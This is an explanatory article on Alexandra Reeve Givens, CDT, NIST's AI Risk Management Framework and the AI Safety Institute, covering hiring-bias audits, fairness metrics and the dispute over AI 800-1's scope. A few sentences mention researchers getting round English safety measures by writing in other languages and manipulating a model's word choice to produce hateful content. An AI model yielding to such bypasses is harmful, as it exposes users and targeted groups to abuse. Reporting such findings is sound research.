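# Alexandra Reeve Givens on NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and the AI Safety Institute

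## What are NIST's AI framework and AI institute, and what does Givens have to do with them?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Later that year the department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to study and test the most advanced models. Alexandra Reeve Givens is president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. She is an outside advocate who has testified to Congress on AI, and CDT comments on NIST's plans and belongs to the group of outside members that works with AISI. Givens and CDT argue that standards work should address discrimination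 in areas such as hiring, housing and lending as well as the dangers of the most powerful models.

### What a voluntary standard can do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists work out how to measure things and publish methods for others to use. They began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and have since tested face, iris and speaker recognition. Elham Tabassi, then head of NIST's trustworthy-AI programme, described the agency as "non-regulatory" in her October 2023 testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. NIST cannot license an AI product or fine the company that sells it, and an employer that ignores the AI RMF breaks no law by doing so.

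Guidance of this kind gains force when somebody with power adopts it. A legislature can decide by law that a company following a named standard has taken reasonable care. A government department can refuse to buy from suppliers that do not follow the standard, and a private customer can make following it a term of a contract, so that ignoring it is a breach. Regulators and courts may also use a standard to judge what a careful company would have done. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that another voluntary NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

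NIST's texts can also become part of outside bodies' formal standards. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a pilot project in which NIST writes a preliminary draft, revises it after public comment and then submits it to a standards organisation. The wording of a NIST document therefore matters more than its voluntary status suggests. If NIST leaves out a harm, a contract or statute that simply refers to the document will probably leave it out too.

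### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST prepared it through a request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size in any sector. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it counts threats to civil liberties and rights among the possible consequences.

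The framework rests on a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system, in NIST's terms, is:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and does it consistently
- safe: it does not put life, health, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results
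- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its output means
- protective of privacy: it limits what others can learn about a person without consent
- fair: its makers and users look for harmful bias and keep it in check

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, since a system that does not do its job is not trustworthy just because it is private or secure. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST does not rank the seven characteristics and leaves the trade-off to the organisation, which should make its choice openly and be able to justify it.

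The passage on bias is closest to Givens's concerns. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions and the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias lies in how people read and use a system's output. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are roughly even across demographic groups may still exclude people with disabilities. Tabassi told Congress that most work on AI bias still focused on computational bias and overlooked human and institutional sources. She proposed a sociotechnical approach, which assesses an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it.

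NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, within any limits set by law or its sector. It says development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, but the organisation makes that judgement. NIST also acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give anyone the incentive to manage risk well.

### One hiring tool, four functions

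The practical part of the AI RMF consists of four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST breaks down into 72 outcomes. They could apply, for example, to a retail chain that wants to buy software to score job applications so that its recruiters need to interview only the top-scoring fifth.

Govern concerns the chain more than the software. Managers work out which laws apply, including those against employment discrimination, and add the tool to the company's inventory of AI systems. Senior executives take responsibility for the decision to use it. Since an outside vendor built the tool, the chain also needs a policy on third-party risks and a plan for when the vendor's system fails.

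Under map, staff write down what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it will affect, which here means applicants who may never know that software scored them. They ask whether recruiters will treat the score as one piece of evidence or as a cut-off. They estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, drawing on earlier uses of similar tools, public incident reports and the views of people outside the project. They might learn that the vendor trained the software on the records of past hires, from years when the chain promoted few women. By the end they should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

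In the Measure stage, the chain tests whether a high score predicts good work under conditions like those in its own shops, and then looks for bias. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software puts 240 men and 160 women in the top fifth. Women then reach an interview at two-thirds of the men's rate, and the chain documents the gap. It may have no figure for disabled applicants, because many do not disclose a disability. NIST asks organisations to write down the risks they cannot measure, so the chain should at least record that this figure is missing. Applicants should also have a way to report problems and appeal.

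The next function is manage, in which the chain has to act on what it found. NIST's options include mitigating a risk, transferring it, avoiding it or accepting it. The chain could have the vendor rework the model, have recruiters read every application, or drop the purchase. If it goes ahead, it should keep monitoring the tool, let people override it, be able to switch it off, and tell those affected about errors. The framework does not define whether the gap between 16 and 24 per cent is too wide. The chain could document the gap, judge it tolerable and remain within the AI RMF, as long as the law allowed it. The framework makes it harder for an employer to overlook discrimination but leaves it to other law to prohibit it.

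NIST expected more specific versions of the framework, which it calls profiles, and gave hiring and fair housing as examples. The profile it published in July 2024 covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is revising the 2023 text.

### The AI Safety Institute

The generative AI profile was one of several tasks that President Biden gave NIST in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NIST had 270 days for the tasks, which also included writing guidance on secure software development for advanced models, starting work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and drawing up guidelines for red-teaming, a structured search for a system's flaws.

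The order addressed both of the concerns that Givens wants standards bodies to handle together. In its statement of principles, Biden said that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantages people who already lack equal opportunity, and he cited the AI RMF as a step towards preventing this. His instructions to NIST, however, named cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas for testing and gave special attention to "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that others adapt for many uses. It counted as dual-use under the order if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control. Discrimination is not in that definition, though the order's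 definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs. An official could have used the text to justify either a broad or a narrow safety institute.

The order led to AISI. On 7 February 2024, the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST, 2024). In a public interview that July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kelly said AISI would test new models before release, write guidance for developers and evaluators, and do research to support both (transcript in CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Days before the interview, AISI had issued AI 800-1, its draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful foundation models.

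Kelly took the narrower view, saying the institute concentrated on frontier models, the most capable ones, because they were new and changing quickly. She said existing regulators already had authority where a company used AI to decide who got a loan or a job. On that view, the retail chain's software falls outside AISI's main work, although the AI RMF clearly covers it.

A consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits supports the institute. NIST announced it on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, though the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank that joined, dates its establishment to November 2023. By July 2024 it had 280 members, according to Kelly, including the leading AI laboratories, health-care and financial firms, and civil society groups. Members contribute to guidelines on red-teaming, capability tests, risk management and the watermarking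 of synthetic content. Kelly had also just launched task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and AI RMF adoption. Through membership, an organisation like CDT can inform NIST's work but cannot decide it.

In August 2024 AISI reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), each company signed a memorandum that set the terms for AISI to receive its major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would study how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and AISI planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. AISI needed the companies' consent to get access because, like the rest of NIST, it was not a regulator. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation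 (CAISI) and gave it a new mission.

### Givens, CDT and who speaks for whom

CDT was founded in 1994. It lobbies policymakers, argues in courts in the United States and Europe, presses companies to change their products, and publishes research. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Givens took over on 11 May 2020. She was previously the founding executive director of the technology policy institute at Georgetown University's law school. Before that, she was chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to CDT's *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), the biography that the Senate received with her testimony that year.

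Givens was interested in discrimination by software before she dealt with NIST's framework. In a 2020 interview with IAPP, she said that CDT had a long history of defending civil liberties and should now pursue them together with civil rights, because people "aren't equally situated to benefit" from individual freedoms. She brought a project on algorithmic fairness and disability rights from Georgetown. She said public discussion of biased algorithms had mostly been about race and gender. Disability was harder to study, because many people do not identify themselves as disabled and their outcomes are difficult to track. The retail chain would have the same difficulty testing its hiring software.

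Much of CDT's technical work on AI comes from its AI Governance Lab, which it set up in 2023 to develop good practice for companies and governments. Miranda Bogen, the founding director, and Kevin Bankston, the senior adviser, had both worked on AI policy at Meta. Bogen told IAPP that people readily agree on high-level principles, but that whether a safeguard works depends on the details of its implementation. She also wanted advocates to have the expertise that people tend to credit only to the companies building AI. Bankston, whose position is close to Givens's, said that regulators should be able to address existential worries while staying focused on the everyday systems that affect people now.

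Givens speaks in her own name in testimony, interviews and signed statements, but CDT, the organisation she runs, makes its submissions to NIST in its own name. One example is *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2 February 2024), which is mostly about generative AI and how to measure its risks. CDT gave Bogen as the contact and stated that it had been a member of the AISI consortium "as of January 2024", shortly before the public announcement. The filing is good evidence of CDT's position, but weak evidence of Givens's own phrasing or of how much weight she would give each technical recommendation.

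CDT does not appear among the organisations that sent NIST comments on the two 2022 drafts of the AI RMF. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) includes comments from OpenAI, Google, the job site Indeed and Workday, which sells personnel software. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) includes comments from Workday again and from three civil liberties groups: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. CDT may still have taken part in the workshops or commented at an earlier stage, but this evidence is not enough to credit CDT or Givens with the framework's treatment of bias. Their statements on the finished AI RMF begin with Givens's Senate testimony in March 2023, followed by CDT's filing of February 2024.

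## What do Givens and CDT want AI standards to do?

Givens and CDT want NIST to turn the AI RMF's general principles into tests and instructions that a particular employer or public agency can use. They also want Congress to make some of that testing compulsory. Givens argued for this herself four times in 2023, and CDT's staff worked out most of the technical detail in filings to NIST in 2021 and 2024.

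### The case from hiring

*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023), delivered to the Senate homeland security committee on 8 March, uses hiring as its main example. Vendors often build tools that screen applicants for traits shared by a company's successful employees. If the company mostly hired men in the past, the tool can learn to prefer men. Amazon dropped an experimental tool that marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges or women's sports teams. Another screener gave higher scores to applicants named Jared whose résumés included the word "lacrosse".

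She also described a researcher who answered part of an automated English-language video interview in German. The software still rated her a 73 per cent personality match for the job, and a psychologist working with the company explained that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice. Amazon's tool measured resemblance to past hires, but the interview score probably had nothing to do with the job. An employer that buys either kind of tool may both discriminate and hire badly.

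Givens drew four lessons from these cases. A flawed tool can repeat the same mistake across a whole sector if many employers buy it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only one company's applicants. Employers also face legal and financial risk, and they have no good standard for judging a vendor's claims. Applicants often do not know that software assessed them, and regulators can see little more than applicants can. Finally, responsibility is split between the company that designs the tool and the many that use it, yet the only way to know whether it works is to audit it repeatedly where they use it.

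The hiring cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Givens's point about applicants and regulators implies that secrecy is part of the reason. Her best evidence of large-scale harm came from public benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly classified 20,000 to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent, partly because of errors in linking databases. Some claimants went bankrupt, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

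### From voluntary guidance to law

Givens praised the AI RMF in March but said businesses needed guidance for their own sectors. She asked NIST to do more work on explainable AI and measuring risk, and to produce profiles and case studies that adapt the framework to particular circumstances. She wanted reliable standards that businesses without technical experts could trust. Other agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, would write much of the sector guidance. They know their sectors, hear complaints directly and have investigative powers that NIST lacks.

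Givens was blunter in her spoken answers, calling the AI RMF "an excellent starting point" that government still had to "operationalize". These answers appear in the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When the chairman, Gary Peters, asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities across many tasks, Givens declined to predict when it might arrive. She said it would raise many of today's problems in "supercharged" form, so government had to get the fundamentals right first.

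In June 2023, Givens pressed the National AI Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts that advises the federal government, to endorse people's substantive rights as well as good procedures. Givens (2023), in *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee*, complained that the committee's first report had not expressly endorsed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections that the Biden White House published in 2022. She considered the Blueprint's values closely aligned with NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI.

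That overlap became the basis of her advice to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 24 October. Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, listed five expectations that she found in the AI RMF and the Blueprint taken together:

- systems should be safe and effective
- they should not discriminate
- they should protect privacy and data
- they should come with notice, explanation and accountability
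- where appropriate, people should have a human alternative

The last item is in the Blueprint but not among NIST's seven characteristics, so the two documents overlap widely but not completely. Even so, a shared list is useful to lawmakers, who can start from terms that companies and agencies already know. Givens also used it to counter the claim that regulation holds back innovation. A small business choosing a hiring tool has no good way to tell whether the tool discriminates, and she argued that baseline standards would give buyers the confidence to adopt AI.

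Givens wanted Congress to write risk management into law because a voluntary standard puts companies that pay for testing at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. But she warned against a law under which companies could "simply self-certify compliance" with vague standards that do not address the harm. A law that only required companies to follow the AI RMF might let the retail chain in the earlier example record its gap between men and women without changing anything. She therefore called for mandatory assessments, a separate ban on discrimination by AI systems, and enough disclosure for regulators, buyers and affected people to understand the risks.

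Givens (2023) gave the most specific version of the proposal in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, delivered to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 13 June. She suggested that Congress require developers to disclose how they design any system that others can use in high-risk settings, to test it with frameworks based on principles like those in the AI RMF and the Blueprint, and to share the analysis with an outside regulator. The public and independent researchers would get some version of the analysis. She described this as a baseline that left room for later rules on highly capable foundation models.

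In the same testimony, Givens asked for independent testing of face recognition under field conditions, because errors can send an innocent person to jail. She did not expect testing to be enough, since even accurate face recognition lets police identify everyone at a protest. She therefore also asked Congress to require warrants and to restrict the technology to serious crimes.

Making tests compulsory is a problem while the methods are still immature, as Givens acknowledged they were. If Congress writes today's measures into law, it may entrench poor ones, but if it names none, it invites the empty self-certification she warned about. Her answer was to legislate and fund research at the same time. This works better for duties to document and disclose, which a company can meet without a perfect measure, than for duties to pass a test, whose value depends on the quality of the test.

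### Mapping harms to safeguards

CDT had asked NIST for more concrete guidance before the AI RMF existed. Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), comments on NIST's *Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* signed by CDT technology specialists Gabriel Nicholas and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, objected that NIST took a universal approach to bias and paid too little attention to the limits of that approach. CDT wanted NIST to tell readers to combine the document with guidance for particular settings, and to add examples of where a biased system could break anti-discrimination law. It also asked for a way to dispute decisions in every AI system, monitoring after release, and a recommendation against deploying any system whose bias cannot be mitigated. That last request was firmer than the later AI RMF, which leaves the judgement to the organisation.

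In February 2024, when NIST was preparing guidance on generative AI, CDT urged it not to treat the technology as needing a separate framework. This was compatible with CDT's support for specific tests and safeguards, which it wanted to sit inside one general process for managing AI risk. It doubted that most organisations had such a process yet. It cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 19 per cent of organisations thought they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risk. A company without that expertise might add safeguards to its new chatbot but neglect the staff and procedures it needed for its other systems.

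CDT then asked NIST for taxonomies of harm, which are structured lists of what can go wrong, with each harm mapped to ways of measuring and reducing it. A résumé-scanning tool carries a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm. A foundation model might cause either harm, and its developer cannot easily estimate the risks without knowing how others will adapt it. With a taxonomy, staff do not have to identify every danger from scratch. They can choose from a "menu" of known safeguards for the common risks and spend their time on the unusual ones. Standards bodies can also specify which safeguards a company must have before release.

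No company can work on a long list of harms all at once, so it has to set priorities. CDT warned NIST against ranking risks mainly by the number of people they are likely to affect. Under such a ranking, a fault that shuts out blind applicants would fall below a minor nuisance for everyone. In 2021 CDT had asked NIST to consider scale as well as severity, because a recommendation algorithm can do slight harm to hundreds of millions of people. Across these filings, CDT treats the number of people affected as one consideration among several. It did not offer a formula for weighing them, so each company still has to decide how to do so and defend its decision.

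### Why a measure needs a stated reason

CDT wrote in 2024 that a measure is valid if it closely tracks what people want to know, and reliable if it gives stable results. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Fairness poses an earlier difficulty, because people have to decide what they mean by the word before they can choose a number to represent it.

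The following figures are an invented illustration. An employer uses a screening tool on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced to interview | 60 | 40 |
| Advanced, and would do the job well | 48 | 32 |
| Precision (third row divided by second) | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate (second row divided by first) | 60% | 40% |

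The tool is equally precise for both groups, since four in five of the people it advances from either group would do the job well. But group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 minimum in the four-fifths rule of thumb. Both calculations are correct. Precision matters to an employer who wants to know whether an interview is worth holding, while the selection rate shows how the tool distributes opportunities between the groups.

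Neither number shows how many good applicants the tool rejected. If 60 people in each group would do the job well, the tool selects 48 of them in group A, or 80 per cent, but only 32 in group B, or 53 per cent. If instead there are 60 such people in group A and only 40 in group B, the tool selects 80 per cent of them in both groups. The table is the same in either case, and the employer will rarely learn which is true, because it does not see how rejected applicants would have performed.

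CDT mentioned equal predictive performance across groups as one possible definition of fairness, and the frequency of positive outcomes as something a company could measure. The illustration shows that these two measures can give conflicting results. A company that reports only "our tool is fair" could pick whichever figure makes it look better. CDT proposed that companies write down the concept they mean to measure and the exact formula they use, and check one measure against others. An outsider can then dispute the choice of measure as well as the calculation.

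The law does not settle the matter either. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whatever the employer intended. The rule is only a screen, since an employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing liability for adverse impact and to review the rules that impose it. He could not repeal the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But agencies can amend or withdraw the guidelines, so an employer should check the current text before relying on the 0.8 figure.

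### Common tests and local ones

One objection to testing every system in its own setting is that it is expensive and produces results that nobody can compare. CDT described a similar tension between common tests and tests designed for a particular use. If all developers use the same test, buyers can compare models, researchers can repeat the results and NIST can set benchmarks. But a foundation model's score may not predict what happens after somebody turns the model into a hiring tool, and two systems may need different definitions of fairness because they affect people differently. CDT asked NIST to encourage evaluators to consider both their shared needs and the particular context, but did not say how much of each would be enough.

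CDT asked for benchmarks built for each language because a common test can go wrong in languages other than English. Many developers assumed that a large model can apply what it learns in one language to others. According to CDT, OpenAI tested GPT-4's performance in other languages with a machine-translated English benchmark, and Google tested Gemini only on mathematical word problems and summaries. Tests like these can miss how native speakers actually use a language. Researchers had also found that users could get round some English safety measures by writing to a model in another language, so a gap in one language weakened protection for everyone. These examples date from 2023.

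Good documentation can make local testing easier. CDT wanted foundation-model developers to record their training data, their safeguards and the tests they ran, in a standard format that the next company in the supply chain could use. That company would know where to start testing, but it would still have to run its own tests. Some studies found that bias in a foundation model carries over into products built on it, and others found that almost all the bias in the product came from the later adaptation. CDT also wanted companies that discovered a fault to be able to report it to the developer.

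These measures only partly answer the objection about cost. CDT noted that young companies are especially unlikely to have staff for managing risk, and a small company cannot run a trial with thousands of applicants. Someone else, probably the vendor or a public body, would have to do that work, and the filing does not settle who should pay.

CDT also cared about who makes these choices. Membership fees keep many public-interest groups out of standards bodies, and a single published standard can cost more than $200 to read. CDT asked NIST to recruit such groups, support them in leading technical committees and consider creating a counterpart to Britain's AI Standards Hub, which helps outsiders follow and join the work. One reason, which CDT gave in 2021, is that members of affected communities may be better than professional auditors at noticing bias.

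### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, loss of privacy, harmful bias, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images. The list includes both frontier risks and civil-rights harms, but NIST limited it to risks with some existing evidence and left out speculative dangers from future systems.

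Several of its features match what CDT had requested five months earlier.

| CDT's request, February 2024 | NIST's profile, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Treat generative AI within general risk management | A companion to the AI RMF that uses its four functions |
| Map harms to safeguards | 12 defined risks, followed by suggested actions |
| Address weaknesses in languages other than English | Names worse performance in other languages and dialects as a source of harm |
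| Pass information down the supply chain | Lists untraceable or badly vetted components as a risk |
| Test with the setting in mind | Describes field tests that simulate the conditions of use |

CDT did not necessarily cause these matches. President Biden had already ordered NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF, and NIST drew on a public working group and several rounds of comments. Some matches are also only partial. NIST named a weakness in other languages, which falls short of building the benchmarks to detect it. It also suggested that organisations might allocate resources by the severity and likelihood of harm. This avoids setting priorities only by the number of people affected, but the passage does not repeat CDT's warning about marginalised groups.

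NIST also acknowledged the problem in the worked example, writing in a footnote that people can disagree about when a disparity between groups counts as a harm because they compare it with different baselines. For its own examples, it chose cases in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. Suppose recruiters without the tool had advanced only 30 of the 100 applicants in group B. The tool's 40 would then be an improvement by NIST's comparison, but the four-fifths rule would still flag the gap with group A.

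## Should a government AI safety institute cover discrimination as well as catastrophic misuse?

NIST's Generative AI Profile listed both weapons and biased decisions as risks. AISI's draft guidance, published the same month, left out discrimination. CDT objected, having already argued that the institute should cover both kinds of risk. By March 2025, CDT had accepted narrower guidance from AISI, as long as developers used other NIST documents to address discrimination.

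### Three claims in one letter

On 18 March 2024, CDT, the research institute Data & Society and 19 other organisations sent the letter *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024) to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Bogen was CDT's contact, and Givens did not sign in her own name.

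The signatories accepted that new risks deserved some attention. They made three claims about the rest of NIST's work:

- there is better evidence for the harms AI causes now than for existential risks
- methods developed for present harms will also help with new ones
- work on new risks should not crowd out work on present harms while NIST's budget is shrinking

Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. To support the claim about evidence, the signatories cited research on racial bias in language models' medical answers, reporting on Medicare insurers that used algorithms to cut off care, and the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false face-recognition match. They called the evidence on existential risks "in many ways speculative". They also quoted the House science committee's complaint that research on world-ending AI is often self-referential and not revised in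 response to expert criticism.

That comparison sets a wide range of present harms against the most extreme future one. AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons lie somewhere in between, and the signatories could be right about extinction but wrong about hacking. Even being right about both would not determine how NIST should spend its money. A legislator may sensibly act on proven harms first, but a measurement agency may learn more by studying a serious risk that nobody can yet measure. The signatories partly answered this point by saying that the methods for measuring present harms were unfinished too.

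The methods they listed were testing before release, explainability, impact assessment, continued measurement and remedies for harm. They thought the same practices could protect against an AI system hijacking critical infrastructure. Givens had made a similar argument to senators in 2023. AISI's first draft of AI 800-1 partly supports this argument, because it was built on the four functions of the AI RMF.

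The measurements carry over less well. A hiring audit compares rates across many applicants, and one odd decision means little. A hacking test measures the most a model can do, so a single successful break-in among fifty failures may be the result that matters. CDT and Data & Society acknowledged later in 2024 that different risks need different experts, red-team tasks and benchmarks. An institute that became good at auditing hiring software would have useful habits for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, but it would still need to design new tests.

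The claim about money is the least developed. The signatories conceded that budget cuts might force hard choices, but they did not propose a split or name anything NIST should drop. They also combined two requests: that NIST as a whole keep working on present harms, and that AISI itself cover "more prosaic automated decision systems". NIST could keep working on present harms while AISI stayed narrow, roughly the arrangement CDT accepted a year later.

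### What AI 800-1 left out

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of AI 800-1, is about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples are weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people. Under the draft, a developer first writes threat profiles, each describing a dangerous capability, someone who might exploit it and what that person could do with it. The developer then estimates how much the model would add to the tools that person already has, decides how much risk is unacceptable, tests the model, and confirms that the risk has been managed before release.

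AISI wrote that the draft did not address "bias, discrimination, and hallucination", the last meaning false output presented as fact. The institute told developers to manage those risks too and referred them to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile.

This boundary separated deliberate threats to public safety from other risks. It did not depend on whether a harm was present or future, since AISI included abusive images and described them as a current harm. The draft does not cover an employer whose software accidentally rejects disabled applicants, however many it rejects.

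In September 2024, CDT and Data & Society told AISI that the exclusion would be "a significant failure" and might suggest to developers that they should care less about misuse that mainly hurts marginalised groups. One of their two reasons was that people can misuse a model to discriminate. Researchers had interfered with how a model chooses its next word and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewarded violence against minorities. CDT and Data & Society also suggested that somebody could exploit a model's biases to discriminate when allocating resources.

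Misuse of this kind fits AISI's own subject, so there seems to be little reason for a guide to misuse to ignore it. But the example is weak support, because it shows that a model can produce hateful material and is not a documented case of someone using a model to deny people jobs or homes. AISI had also limited the draft to serious risks to public safety, so CDT and Data & Society would have needed to show that discriminatory misuse met that test or that AISI should change it.

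Their other reason was that the harms AISI did include affect some groups more than others. Non-consensual intimate imagery disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ people. They added an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were of this kind, though this figure does not measure whom the videos target. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or money, also affects age groups differently.

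Safeguards can also protect some groups less than others. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ people more often than images of other people. If a tool for detecting abusive images had the same weakness, it would protect LGBTQ people less. This is the best argument in the filing because it applies even to an institute concerned only with misuse. A developer that does not check its detector group by group cannot know which groups it fails to protect. But the argument supports testing safeguards for bias, which is a much smaller job than covering discrimination in hiring or lending.

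### From "a significant failure" to "a marked improvement"

AISI issued a second draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the first. AISI added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also advised other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

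CDT responded in March 2025, this time without Data & Society, and called the new draft "a marked improvement".

| Subject | CDT and Data & Society, September 2024 | CDT, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Add bias, discrimination and hallucination | One document cannot cover every risk; use the AI RMF and Generative AI Profile for the others |
| Experts | Involve social scientists, public health experts and advocacy groups throughout | Include social scientists, and make sure some experts are independent of the developer |
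| Other companies | Tell those adapting a model how fragile its safeguards are | Welcomes the new advice for them |
| Benefits and risks | Explain how developers weigh one against the other | Welcomes fuller guidance on this |
| Privacy | Not among the main recommendations | Monitor misuse without reading users' conversations indiscriminately |

AISI changed the scope less than CDT's new tone suggests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) still leaves out discrimination and refers readers to the same three documents as before. It no longer names bias, discrimination or hallucination, and says only that it does not address "all important risks" from foundation models. CDT nevertheless thanked AISI for making the limits more explicit. That is fair for accidental harms, which AISI now expressly ruled out, but the July text was clearer about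 discrimination.

The reference to other NIST guidance, on which CDT now relied, was already in the first draft, so it was not a concession that CDT had won. CDT and Data & Society had not discussed it when they objected to the scope. The main change was in CDT's own standard. In September it wanted this document to cover discrimination, but in March it wanted developers to keep working on discrimination with other guidance, and none of its three recommendations asked AISI to put the subject back.

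CDT did not explain the change. It may have cared more about the improvements it had obtained elsewhere in the draft. The new administration that took office in January may also have changed what CDT thought it could get. Data & Society did not join the March filing, so its position by then is unclear.

The later position fits what CDT told NIST in February 2024, when it asked for specific safeguards within one general process for managing AI risk. A separate guide to misuse is not a problem if companies also use the general framework. But both documents are voluntary, so a developer could follow every recommendation in AI 800-1 without using the AI RMF.

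NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-1. NIST (2026) still listed both versions as current drafts on 2 March. That list is weak evidence by itself because it also includes drafts from 2020, but the institute's news feed, which runs to late November 2026, has no announcement of a final version either. The feed does include later documents in the same series, such as AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses, and uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do.

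### The case for a specialist institute

In November 2024, at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, Raimondo said AISI was "laser focused" on national security and public safety, with a team of scientists and engineers developing tests (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*). She also warned of mass unemployment and worsening inequality, for which she proposed better education and training and slower deployment, but she did not mention discrimination.

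This division of labour had practical reasons behind it. In the first draft of AI 800-1, AISI noted that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded and that few people have the expertise to assess the risk. A government institute can work with security agencies on classified material, which most universities and nonprofits cannot. Outsiders have exposed biased hiring tools, although secrecy makes finding them harder. If AISI had few specialists and little money, it could do the most good on problems that nobody outside government could study. Adding hiring, housing and benefits would have required people with different training and left less money for work on weapons and cyberattacks.

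On staffing, CDT answered that technical specialists are not enough even for security work. CDT and Data & Society warned that a red team of experts in complex cyberattacks might overlook simple phishing, and that biologists might miss how disinformation could worsen an outbreak. In March 2025, CDT accepted that developers cannot safely share some information about threats, but it still wanted independent experts involved, with protections where necessary. This is good advice for a narrow institute, but it does not show that the institute should also audit hiring tools. In the letter and the two filings, CDT did not address the argument about work that only government can do.

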